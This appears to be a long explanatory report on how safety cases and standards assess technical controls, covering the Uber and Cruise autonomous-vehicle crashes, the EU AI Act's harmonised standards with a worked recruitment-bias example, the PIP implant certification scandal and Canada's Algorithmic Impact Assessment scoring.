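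Both were real engineering problems, and switching City Safety off would have been defensible if Uber had replaced it with something as good. But Uber's software braked less hard than City Safety, and it did not brake hard merely to soften an unavoidable impact. Uber later solved both problems by moving its radars to another frequency and agreeing with Volvo when each system would take priority. When road tests resumed in December 2018, nine months after the crash, City Safety was running alongside Uber's software.

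Volvo then simulated what City Safety would have done in Tempe, using 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and angle. The system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before. Even if the driver didn't react, the car avoided her in 17 of the variations, because braking gave her time to get out of its path. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

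Volvo had an interest in this result. Its engineers also assumed ideal sensors and a pedestrian walking in a straight line at constant speed, and they did not weight the variations by likelihood, so 17 out of 20 does not mean an 85% chance of avoiding her. When the simulated braking began, the car was going slightly faster than 43 mph, the upper limit of City Safety's stated range for pedestrians. But Thatcham Research, a British test centre, drove a standard XC90 at the same speed towards a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. City Safety would probably have saved the woman's life.

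Before the crash, Volvo's test results would have given an assessor good evidence about an XC90 with a person driving. City Safety did not operate in automated mode, so its effectiveness did not matter there.

Uber also ran a simulation, in which its September 2018 software classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time to prevent the crash. This is weaker evidence, because Uber's engineers already knew about the crash when they revised the software, so the result does little to show how the software would handle an unfamiliar case.

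### The operator as the last control

City Safety was off and Uber's own software suppressed its actions in emergencies, so the operator had to respond to any hazard the software missed. Uber told operators to keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake. The software did not alert them when action suppression began, so they had to notice the emergency themselves.

One second is also too short for most people to react. Exponent, an engineering consultancy, reviewed research on reaction times in a report that the robotaxi company Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator after a later crash. Exponent found that most drivers respond within about 1.5 seconds to an obvious hazard straight ahead, and take 2 to 3 seconds for an unexpected one at night. Uber's operator could therefore help only by spotting the woman well before the software registered an emergency. The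 NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice her and start braking, which was enough to avoid the crash.

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She was looking down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving, and glanced down 23 times in the last three minutes. She looked down six seconds before impact and up again one second before it. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators among the contributing factors.

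It also faulted Uber for doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency of people supervising an automated system to stop watching it properly. Experiments and accident studies have found this in air traffic control, aviation and shipping, and people get worse at noticing failures as the failures become rarer. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and the operator had completed it 73 times in automated mode. The operator was likely to become less reliable as a backup as the software improved, so an assessor could not treat their failures as independent and multiply the two failure rates.

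Uber had made the operator's job harder a few months earlier. Until autumn 2017, each test car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. Uber then installed a simpler tablet and gave both tasks to one person, which let it run more cars. The operator now had to look away from the road occasionally to use the tablet, and no longer had a colleague who would have noticed the phone.

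The company also had evidence that operators were not always watching. Between April 2017 and February 2018, managers reviewing video from inside the cars caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones. They retrained nine and dismissed nine. But managers seldom checked the video unless someone had reported a problem, so Uber did not know how common phone use was. After the crash, it put a second person back in each car and installed a camera system that chimes when the operator looks away for several seconds and alerts a supervisor.

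Those changes make human supervision more credible, mainly because an assessor can use the camera to measure how much of the time operators watch the road, instead of relying on a job description. The credit given to the operator as a control should depend on that measurement and on whether the design gives operators enough time to react.

### Cruise: a safe stop that dragged a pedestrian

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, ran robotaxis in San Francisco with nobody in the driver's seat. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing against the signal and threw her in front of a Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. A twentieth of a second later it set off again and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

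The second movement was a safety measure. After a collision, the software was supposed to bring the car to a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. It chose its response partly by estimating where the impact had occurred. It would have made an emergency stop for a frontal collision with a person, but it registered a side impact and so pulled over to the outermost lane.

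Exponent traced the wrong choice to the last moments before the impact. The woman was so close that the car's body hid most of her from the lidar. Only a raised leg, bent out towards the next lane, remained in view, so the software placed her at the side of the car. The car was already in the outermost lane and should have counted as parked, but its digital map mislabelled the edge of the lane.

No part of the software had identified the woman underneath the car. As the car dragged her, her body resisted its motion and made a wheel spin. A monitor for mechanical problems detected the mismatch in wheel speeds and stopped the car, which might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

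Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that a "minimal risk condition" need not minimise risk. He thinks the robotaxi should have waited for Cruise's remote staff, who connected within five seconds but found it already moving. He suspects that earlier criticism of stalled robotaxis blocking traffic influenced the design. That criticism had some basis, since a car stopped in a live lane can obstruct a fire engine or cause another crash. Cruise's engineers built a control against that hazard, but it created a worse one in a situation they had not planned for. Waiting a few seconds for a human to look at the cameras would have done little harm.

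The two analyses differ more on the first impact than on the dragging. Exponent concluded that the car might not have been able to avoid the woman even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision. Koopman, working from the same report, stresses that braking immediately when she entered the lane would have avoided hitting her. There is little dispute about the dragging, because Exponent accepted that an attentive human would not have driven on without investigating.

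Cruise then made the evidence harder to examine. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met its regulators the next day, but nobody pointed it out in the initial meetings, and the first written report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) omitted it. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles and told regulators that a car running the updated version would have stayed still. NHTSA closed its investigation with that document, after Cruise had ceased operations.

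### Faults and inadequate designs

Uber's system reported no sensor or system failure during the Tempe trip, and Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the Cruise crash. Both cars would therefore have counted as safe under a definition that required only that every component work.

Carmakers use two international standards for these different problems. ISO 26262, first published in 2011, covers functional safety, meaning hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical or electronic systems, such as a brake controller that short-circuits. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the car is exposed to the situation, and how easily the driver or others could avoid the harm. The ratings determine how strict the development process must be, from level A to level D. The third rating was a weak point in Tempe, where Uber's design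 relied on the driver being able to take control in about a second.

ISO 21448, published in full in 2022, covers the "safety of the intended functionality". It deals with systems that work as designed but are inadequate for some situations, and with reasonably foreseeable misuse. Engineers look for conditions that could trigger dangerous behaviour, and sort scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are already known. They then try to reduce the known hazards and use testing to find unknown ones.

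Most of what went wrong in the two crashes falls under ISO 21448. Uber's software discarded the woman's earlier positions by design, and an operator watching television in a self-driving car is a foreseeable misuse. Jaywalking was a known hazard that Uber had left to the operator. The Cruise crash is closer to an unknown hazard, and Cruise staff used the phrase "insane hypothetical" when they discussed whether the car could have tracked the pedestrian throughout the crash. Koopman responds that a developer's sense of what is reasonable should not override methodical analysis.

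The boundary between a fault and an inadequate design is not always clear. Cruise's mislabelled map could count as a fault in the data, or as a sign that the design could not tolerate the errors that any large map will contain. If separate teams handle faults and inadequate designs, each may assume that the other has dealt with the map.

### Safety cases for vehicles, and AI in safety functions

UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, requires a safety case that covers the whole vehicle and the operations around it, including maintenance, maps and remote assistance. Koopman led the drafting. The standard lists hazards and common mistakes that the safety case must address, and requires an independent assessment. Companies must also choose measurements that test the safety case's claims once vehicles are on the road. The standard doesn't set an acceptable crash rate or prescribe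 any particular road test.

The standard applies to vehicles without a human supervisor, but its method would have exposed weaknesses in the safety argument for Uber's test cars. The top claim might have been that the cars did not expose pedestrians to unreasonable risk. Three claims would have supported it: the software avoids people crossing the road, emergency braking deals with those it misses, and the operator deals with the rest. The first claim was false outside crosswalks and the second was largely false in automated mode, so safety depended almost entirely on the operator. Uber's best evidence on that third claim was a training record and the fact that 18 people had been caught using their phones. Uber could have used the cameras already in the cars to measure how often operators looked at the road. It is less certain that Uber's managers would have acted on such a safety case, given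 what happened to the Nimrod's hazard log. A list of common mistakes would have helped Cruise less, because Cruise's engineers needed to think of a situation that nobody had yet written down.

Machine learning adds a further difficulty because functional safety standards rely on engineers specifying what software must do and then checking the software against the specification. Nobody can write a complete specification of what a pedestrian looks like, so developers train a neural network on examples instead. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report published in 2024, addresses this by classifying uses of AI in two ways. The first is how much influence the AI has, from making decisions inside a safety function to having no effect on it. The second is whether engineers can assure the technology with existing standards, can do so only with extra methods that fill the gaps, or have no known method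 for doing so.

In one of the designs the document describes, a simpler, conventional system supervises the AI and can restrict or override it. Running City Safety beside Uber's software follows a similar idea. The document is guidance and contains no requirements, so a company cannot claim to conform to it. ISO and its partner body, the IEC, have been developing a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and worked examples.

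### The UN rules and the crash record

On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum on vehicle rules approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The first of the two instruments, a Global Technical Regulation, requires manufacturers to document a comprehensive safety case, run a safety management system, test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and report on their vehicles' performance after release, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The second, a UN Regulation, sets common provisions for approving vehicles, from passenger cars to buses and lorries. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes the framework as "built around a safety-case approach".

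The legal effect will differ between countries. Members of the UN's 1958 vehicle agreement, including Japan and the EU member states, can recognise each other's approvals under the UN Regulation. The United States belongs only to a 1998 agreement, under which it would still have to write the technical regulation into its own law. ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) gives late July 2026 for entry into force, while The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027, possibly because they refer to different instruments. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the motoring federation FIA welcomed the rules but called them a beginning "rather than the definitive validation of this technology".

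A safety case can also draw on the crash record, but measuring rare harms takes many miles of driving. By its own count, Cruise had driven more than five million miles before October 2023 without injuring a pedestrian. When no events occur in n miles, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Cruise's true rate could therefore have been as high as about one injury every 1.7 million miles. American drivers injure very roughly one pedestrian every 45 million miles, and more often in dense cities, so Cruise's record could not show that its cars were as safe as human drivers.

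The best safety evidence for a driverless service comes from Waymo. Kusano and colleagues (2025) compared 56.7 million of its driverless miles with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. They found 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury and 92% fewer that injured a pedestrian. The researchers work for Waymo and had to estimate how many human crashes go unreported, but these limitations are unlikely to explain such large differences.

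The study provides much weaker evidence about deaths. At the American average of about 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles, a company's cars would need to drive roughly 240 million miles without a death to show, with the same confidence, that they are no worse than average. The results also cover only the cities, roads and software versions in the study, and an average can hide a specific flaw. In December 2025 Waymo announced a software recall because its cars had repeatedly driven past stopped school buses. It reported no injuries from these incidents, so they would not have appeared in its injury statistics.

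## European standards for high-risk AI: what conformity establishes

UL 4600 helps a company argue that its vehicles are safe, but the company must still persuade readers of the argument. In the European Union, following some standards also brings a legal advantage under the AI Act, published in July 2024. The Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems. If a provider follows the right standard, authorities must presume that the provider meets the requirements the standard covers. A provider is the company or public body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies or uses it under its own name. The Act treats a system as high-risk when it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as lifts, or when people use it in a listed sensitive area, such as recruitment, education, credit or policing.

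### From the law to the presumption

The Act states its requirements broadly. Article 9 requires a risk management system covering the AI system's whole life. Article 17 requires a quality management system, meaning written policies and procedures for designing, testing, monitoring and correcting AI systems. The articles in between cover data, documentation, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. None of these articles sets a figure that a system must reach. Since 1985, EU legislators have written "essential requirements" for products and left the technical detail to standards, as the European Commission explained in a reply to the European Ombudsman.

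In May 2023 the European Commission formally asked CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies, to write standards for high-risk AI. The request covers ten subjects, from risk management to conformity assessment. The drafts are written by JTC 21, a joint committee the two organisations set up in June 2021. Commission officials attend its meetings to explain the law, but they have no vote and do no drafting. Each draft then goes to a public enquiry, where national members and anyone else with an interest can comment.

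A standard published by CEN and CENELEC has no legal effect until the European Commission cites it in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette. The Commission first checks the standard against the Act and the original request. Once the standard is cited, Article 40 creates a presumption of conformity. This presumption extends only to the requirements "covered by those standards or parts thereof", in the words of the Commission's revised request. An annex to each standard maps its clauses to the legal requirements they cover.

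According to the European Commission's guidance on AI standards, the presumption of conformity shifts the burden of proof from the provider, which would otherwise have to show that it complies, to the authority, which must show that the provider doesn't. This shift adds no evidence about the product. Providers may also ignore the standards and prove compliance in some other way.

### One standard in force and one in draft

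The two standards that matter most for judging a technical control are EN 18286, which concerns the company, and prEN 18228, which concerns the risks of a particular system ("pr" marks a draft).

| | EN 18286 | prEN 18228 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The provider's quality management system | The process for managing an AI system's risks |
| Legal requirement | Article 17 | Article 9 |
| Status in late 2026 | Cited in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026 | Draft; the German public enquiry ended on 11 November 2026 |
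| Presumption of conformity | Yes, for what it covers of Article 17 | None yet |

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first of these standards, EN 18286, on 30 July with the words "This standard changes everything". Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 cited the standard, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation. A week later, the European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025) still listed it as the only harmonised standard for the Act.

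JTC 21 submitted prEN 18228 for enquiry in May 2026, and DIN, Germany's standards body, opened its own consultation on *AI Risk Management* (2026) in September. The draft may then skip the final formal vote under an exceptional measure described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The measure allows this for AI standards if the enquiry goes well, and the committee leaves the comments for the next version. A serious gap found during the enquiry might therefore remain in the first edition, and the Commission would have to catch it before citing the standard.

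EN 18286 covers an organisation's working methods. The enquiry draft, CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), equates quality with meeting the Act's requirements for providers. Its clauses deal with staff competence, design, data, suppliers, changes to systems, monitoring after release and the reporting of serious incidents. The draft defines "effectiveness" as the extent to which an organisation carries out its planned activities and achieves its planned results. This differs from the share of harmful events a control stops, so a company that planned to test its bias filter every quarter and file the results could call the plan effective even if the filter did very little.

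The Commission considered using ISO/IEC 42001 for Article 17, but found that it had different aims and a different idea of risk. Under the Commission's checklist for harmonised standards, requirements should concern a product's design and properties, not a company's competence or resources. EN 18286 fits this awkwardly, because its draft has whole clauses on competence and resources. JTC 21 could hardly have left them out, because Article 17 itself regulates the company. But the only AI standard that currently gives a presumption of conformity is about organisations, and readers can easily think it covers more. In CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), the consumer body ANEC welcomes it as "stronger safeguards against unsafe, unfair or misleading AI". Good procedures make unfair products less likely, but conformity with the standard has the same limit as an ISO/IEC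 42001 certificate.

### A recruitment tool under the draft risk standard

CEN-CENELEC's draft *AI Risk Management* (2026) deals more directly with the product. It builds on product-safety practice and takes some of its vocabulary from ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices. It covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and excludes risks to the organisation itself.

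A hypothetical company sells software that ranks job applicants. The software learned from past hiring decisions, which favoured men. The company has added a bias filter that deletes names, photographs, dates of birth and words that reveal an applicant's sex from each CV before the software reads it.

The company first writes down the system's intended purpose and any misuse, deliberate or accidental, that it can reasonably foresee. A recruiter might, for example, reject everyone outside the top 20 without reading their applications. The company then traces how a hazard leads to harm. Here the hazard is a model that has learned to rank men higher. It becomes dangerous when an employer relies on the ranking, and the harm is that a qualified woman loses an interview. An auditor who approves this analysis can confirm that the company searched methodically and kept a record, but not that the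 list of hazards is complete.

Next the company estimates the risk. It runs the software without the filter on 10,000 past applications from equally qualified people, half of them women. The software recommends 30% of the men for interview and 18% of the women, so the women's rate is 60% of the men's.

The company has to write its own criteria for whether 0.6 is acceptable. The draft requires "objective criteria for risk acceptability but does not specify acceptable risk levels". Suppose the company chooses a minimum ratio of 0.8, borrowing the four-fifths rule that American agencies have used since 1978 to flag possible discrimination in hiring. The software would then fail, and the company would have to reduce the risk.

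Article 9 sets an order of preference for managing risks. A provider should first eliminate or reduce the risk through design, as far as technically feasible. It should then add protective measures against the remaining risk, and finally give users information and, where appropriate, training. The draft has its own clauses on this hierarchy. For the recruitment software, a design change might mean training the model on how well people did their jobs instead of on which candidates managers hired. The bias filter is a protective measure, so a company that went straight to the filter should have to explain why it couldn't fix the model. Passing this step shows that the company considered the alternatives, though its view of what was feasible may have depended on its budget.

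The company must then verify the filter. The draft defines verification as confirming, with objective evidence, that something fulfils specified requirements, so the result depends heavily on the specification. If the specification requires the filter to delete names and the filter deletes 99.5% of them, the filter passes. An applicant's sex may still affect the rankings, because the model may infer it from hobbies or from the wording of the CV.

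A better test measures the outcome. With the filter on, the software recommends 25.5% of the women, and the ratio rises to 0.85. This residual risk meets the company's criterion, but the 5,000 women in the test still receive 225 fewer recommendations than the 5,000 equally qualified men. A competitor with a minimum ratio of 0.9 would have to reject the same software.

The company's freedom to choose has limits. It must take the generally acknowledged state of the art into account, and the draft has annexes on the evidence for acceptability criteria and on fundamental rights. A minimum ratio of 0.3 would be very hard to defend, but the draft contains no figure that would settle a dispute between 0.8 and 0.9. EU equality law applies alongside the AI Act, so an applicant can still sue for discrimination when the software has met every criterion in the company's file.

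A control can also create a new risk, as Cruise's pull-over manoeuvre did. The filter deletes "maternity leave", among other words, so a year's leave looks like an unexplained gap, and the model marks down applicants with such gaps. ISO 14971 requires manufacturers of medical devices to check whether a control has introduced new hazards, and the same check would be just as useful here. The company would need to compare how women who had taken leave rank with the filter and without it, because their rankings could get worse even if the average for all women improved.

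An average can also hide a low rate for a smaller group. Suppose 1,000 of the 5,000 women are over 50, and the software recommends 13.5% of them, compared with 28.5% of the younger women. The rate for all women is still 25.5%, but the older women's rate is 0.45 times the men's. The filter removes their dates of birth but leaves their 30 years of work history, which indicates their age. If the company never listed age and sex together as a hazard, it can pass every step without comparing older women's rate with men's.

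The filter may also cover too few languages, which is a particular problem in Europe. If it works only on CVs in English, the ratio for other languages stays at 0.6. For an employer that receives a third of its applications in German, the software would recommend about 23% of women, a ratio of 0.77, which fails the company's own criterion. Further tests on the company's English archive would not reveal this problem, but the draft provides for testing in real-world conditions, and a trial with that employer probably would.

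Finally, the company must judge the overall residual risk, meaning whether all the remaining risks are acceptable together. The draft treats the criteria for this separately because several risks that are tolerable alone may be too much in combination. No common unit exists for adding an unfair ranking to a leak of applicants' CVs, so this step relies heavily on judgement. After release, the company must keep collecting information and act on it, which will work only if employers record who applied and who got an interview.

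A complete risk file would therefore be much better evidence about the software than a certificate for the company's quality system. Its value depends on details such as which groups the company compared, which languages it tested and what ratio it accepted. The bare statement that the software conforms to the standard would include none of these details.

For most of the listed high-risk uses, including recruitment, the Act also lets providers assess their own systems and sell them without an outside certifier reviewing the documentation first.

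### The PIP implants and what certifiers must inspect

Certification by an outside body does not guarantee compliance either. For years, the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled most of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel in its approved design. Hundreds of thousands of women bought PIP implants, which proved more likely to rupture than other makes. The German certification company TÜV Rheinland had approved PIP's quality system under the EU's medical devices directive, which allowed PIP to put the CE mark on its implants. TÜV Rheinland announced its visits in advance, and PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone before the auditors arrived. French inspectors found it in March 2010, and a court convicted PIP's founder of fraud in 2013.

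Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her PIP implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that the certifier would have discovered the fraud if it had looked at PIP's delivery notes and invoices. The German Federal Court of Justice asked the EU's Court of Justice what the directive required of certifiers. In *Schmitt* (C-219/15), decided on 16 February 2017, the Court ruled that certifiers had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, test devices or examine a manufacturer's business records. But if they had evidence that a device might not comply, they had to take all the steps necessary to meet their obligations. The Court accepted that the purpose of certification was to protect patients, but left the conditions for compensation to national law.

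The German court dismissed Schmitt's claim in June 2017, but the Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV Rheinland negligent in May 2021.

The PIP case strongly supports the worry that people mistake a certified process for a certified product. Surgeons and patients treated the CE mark as evidence about the implant itself, but the auditors had mostly checked documents in which PIP described how it made implants. Patients could learn very little from the pass, because a dishonest company can pass an announced audit of its paperwork almost as easily as an honest one. A laboratory test of the gel in a few implants could have distinguished the two.

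But the scandal is weaker evidence against process standards themselves, because PIP was breaking its own written procedures. An auditor who compared its purchases of approved gel with its output might have noticed this. The audits were too shallow, and the rule in *Schmitt* did little to make them more thorough. It requires certifiers to investigate only when they have grounds for suspicion, which they will rarely find without investigating. EU legislators evidently saw this problem, and the medical devices regulation they adopted in 2017 requires unannounced audits at least once every five years, during which certifiers generally have to test samples.

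*Schmitt* interpreted the old medical devices directive, so it doesn't settle what the AI Act requires. Where the Act involves an outside certifier, as it does for some biometric systems, the certifier can demand further tests and must run its own if the provider's are inadequate. This improves on the rules that governed PIP, but it doesn't apply to the recruitment software, which has no certifier. Software is also easier to change than an implant, and the company could replace the ranking model overnight without changing its written procedures.

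### Why European standards regulate the process

Software is easy to change, which is also the main argument for process standards. A test result describes only the version tested, but a quality system can require the company to repeat the test whenever it changes the model, the data or the instructions to users. Such a procedure should catch a change like Uber's decision to put one operator in each test car instead of two, provided that somebody has the authority to block the change.

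Standards also take six years to write on average, which the Commission wants to cut to four, according to *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (*The Brussels Times*, 2026). JTC 21 began work in June 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the Commission cited its first standard more than five years later. If the committee had written a fixed test for language models at the start, it would be badly out of date, and companies would have had years to train their systems to pass it.

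Fairness limits may also need to vary by use. A single limit on the ratio between men's and women's success rates might suit software that ranks thousands of similar applications, but for a specialist post with 12 applicants, one person's result could decide whether the software passed. The provider knows more about these differences between uses than a standards committee in Brussels does.

These are good reasons not to write permanent pass marks into a standard, but less convincing reasons to leave out measurement. A standard could require every provider of recruitment software to report success rates by sex, age and language, and to repeat the comparison after each major change, without fixing the acceptable ratio. Outsiders could then compare products, and companies with generous criteria would have to defend them. The Commission's checklist already favours reproducible tests that objectively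 demonstrate compliance. A dozen officials reviewed all the draft AI standards in February 2025 and identified the level of detail in the technical requirements as one of the main problems.

### Who decides questions of rights

Setting a minimum ratio of 0.8 means deciding how much unequal treatment applicants must accept, a decision people would normally expect a parliament or a court to make. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 about the role of private standards bodies. It argued that a few large companies dominated the work on AI standards and that the public couldn't see whom the experts represented. It also relied on *James Elliott Construction*, a 2016 ruling in which the Court of Justice held that harmonised standards form part of EU law.

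The European Commission replied that drafting such standards takes technical expertise, much of which is in industry, and that companies are the main users. It pointed to safeguards at each stage. Anyone can comment on a draft, the Commission reviews the final text, and the European Parliament or a member state can object formally after citation. Groups representing small businesses, consumers, trade unions and environmental interests also take part. The small-business group leads the working group that wrote EN 18286 and prEN 18228.

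On the balance of interests, the Commission cited a questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of JTC 21. This is weak evidence because the Commission holds no official figures, the membership list omits professional affiliations, and an "independent" expert may be a consultant with clients. The code of conduct also limits what participants can reveal about one another's affiliations. The Commission therefore can't refute Corporate Europe Observatory's claim about who dominates the committee, though that claim may be wrong.

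The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Ombudsman found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission meaningfully reviews standards before approving them. The Ombudsman also encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency. The decision largely answers the charge that nobody supervises the committee, but it doesn't settle how much unequal treatment is acceptable, which the Ombudsman was not examining.

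The technical committee behind prEN 18228 has declined to set the limits on people's rights and has left that decision to each provider. Critics' fear that a technical committee will set those limits therefore does not quite fit this standard. The committee has stayed within its mandate, but the decision now belongs to the party with the most to gain from a lenient answer. Courts can correct a bad choice later if an applicant finds out about it and can afford to sue.

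Rights also may not fit into a calculation of risk at all. The draft weighs harm by its probability, which suits a hazard such as a faulty brake, but a person who suffers unlawful discrimination has a valid claim however rare such cases are. EU law does allow proportionate limits on many rights. For example, an employer can sometimes justify a practice that disadvantages one group if it has a legitimate aim and uses necessary means. The draft's annex on fundamental rights addresses the fact that the law protects some rights more strongly than others. Risk analysis can help a company find out whom its software disadvantages and by how much, but a risk score can't determine whether the disadvantage is lawful. Some users of these systems can also consider that question in the Act's fundamental rights impact assessments.

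### The delay to the high-risk rules

The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, or a year later for AI in regulated products. The standards were not ready, as CEN and CENELEC had missed a deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one of August 2025. The EU therefore amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amendment entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original start date. It also bans AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate material.

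The rules for listed sensitive uses, such as recruitment, will now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026) explains that delays in preparing standards and in setting up national authorities and conformity assessment had made compliance more burdensome than legislators expected.

The delay was reasonable for small providers, who would have struggled to work out on their own what Article 9 requires. But standards are voluntary under the Act, and a company can list hazards and measure success rates without one. The delay was harder on the people these systems assess, such as job applicants, who will wait another 16 months for protections the EU had already agreed.

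The new dates apply whether or not the standards are ready. If the European Commission hasn't cited a risk management standard by December 2027, Article 9 will still apply, and providers of recruitment software will have to prove compliance without the presumption of conformity. The Commission can write "common specifications" itself, but it told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so at that stage. It also said it might issue guidance to fill the gap.

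## Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment: how a questionnaire gives credit for controls

Under the draft European risk standard, providers will largely set their own limits on acceptable risk, but Canada's federal departments have less freedom. They fill in a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which converts their answers into points, and the total determines which safeguards an automated system needs. A department that reports enough controls lowers its risk score, which can remove the requirement that a human make the final decision.

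The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* has required the questionnaire for new systems since April 2020. The directive covers any technology that "assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers" in an administrative decision, such as whether someone gets a permit or a benefit, so it applies to hand-written rules as well as machine learning. Departments complete the questionnaire when they begin designing a system and again before they put it into use, and must publish the final results.

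### How points become duties

The *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is published by the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which supports the committee of ministers that oversees federal administration. The May 2026 version of the questionnaire has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. Questions about data account for 55 of the risk points, and questions about the decision's effects account for 52. The remaining risk questions concern the project, the system, the algorithm and the type of decision.

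The risk points add up to the raw impact score. As a percentage of the maximum, a score of up to 25% puts a system in Level I (little to no impact), 26% to 50% in Level II (moderate), 51% to 75% in Level III (high) and anything above that in Level IV (very high). The directive's 2023 text attaches these duties to the levels:

| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
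| Final decision | System may decide alone | System may decide alone | A human must decide | A human must decide |
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head, the department's top official | Treasury Board |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Recurring courses, with proof of completion |
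| Notice to the public | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and published documentation | Notice and published documentation |

The Treasury Board amended the directive on 24 June 2025. The consultation draft, Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), kept the requirements for a human decision and the number of experts, but proposed that an assistant deputy minister also approve systems at Levels I and II. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) still describes the human decision as mandatory at the two highest levels.

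The tool adds points together, so severe effects on people do not by themselves produce a high level. A system with the maximum 52 points for impact, 8 for the type of decision, and no other risk points would score 60 out of 169, or 36%, which is Level II. Real systems usually pick up points elsewhere, especially if they use personal information, but a system that could severely harm someone may still need points for messy data to reach Level III.

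### The 15% discount

If a department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, the tool deducts 15% from the raw score. Below 80% it deducts nothing.

Suppose a system has a raw score of 55%, which puts it in Level III. With a mitigation score of 80%, its current score becomes

0.85 × 55% = 46.75%,

and it drops to Level II. With a mitigation score of 79%, it stays at 55% and in Level III. In points, 61 out of 77 is 79.2% and 62 is 80.5%, so a single point can decide whether a human has to make the final decision. That one point also takes about 14 points off the raw score.

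The drop to Level II also removes the requirements for the deputy head's approval, the training courses and the published documentation. The minimum for peer review is still one expert, according to guidance from the Government of Canada (2025).

Many systems would keep the same duties with or without the discount. For example, a raw score of 65% falls to 55.25%, which is still Level III. The discount changes the level only for raw scores of roughly 26% to 29%, 51% to 59% and 76% to 88%. A system in the last of these ranges drops from Level IV to Level III and no longer needs the Treasury Board's approval or a second expert.

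### What earns the credit

If the system at 55% decided claims for disability benefits, a human decision-maker would be there to catch mistakes in cases the designers didn't foresee, such as a claimant with two rare conditions that make each other worse. The mitigation questions cover consultations, data quality, procedural fairness and privacy. Representative data should make such mistakes rarer, and a good appeals process lets the claimant get one corrected, though perhaps after weeks without income. Removing names from stored records protects claimants if the records leak, but it doesn't help someone the system has wrongly refused.

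The tool adds up the points for all these measures, so privacy points can help remove a safeguard against wrong decisions. A department could earn none of the 10 points for consultations and still reach 87%. Nothing in the mitigation areas is equivalent to the deputy head's approval, which makes a senior person answerable for the residual risk.

The discount is defensible if the controls work. A system with sound data, clear reasons for its decisions and a quick appeal process is less dangerous than one without them, and departments are more likely to build these things if they get credit for them. But departments have to produce documentary evidence only when someone requests it, so a team can collect points for an audit trail that nobody has tried to use. The questionnaire would also have given points for the fire protection credited in the Nimrod's safety case.

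The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments that don't know an answer to choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because a department gets no credit for a control it can't confirm. But it can understate risk on the risk questions. A team that has never checked whether its system performs worse for some groups can score lower on risk than a team that checked and found a problem.

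### The work permit tools

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) uses two tools to sort work permit applications from people already in the country. One handles permits for recent graduates and the other handles extensions. Staff wrote all of the tools' rules without using machine learning. The tools find applicants eligible in routine cases and send the rest to officers for a full assessment. Officers check every applicant's admissibility and make the final decision, and only they can refuse an application.

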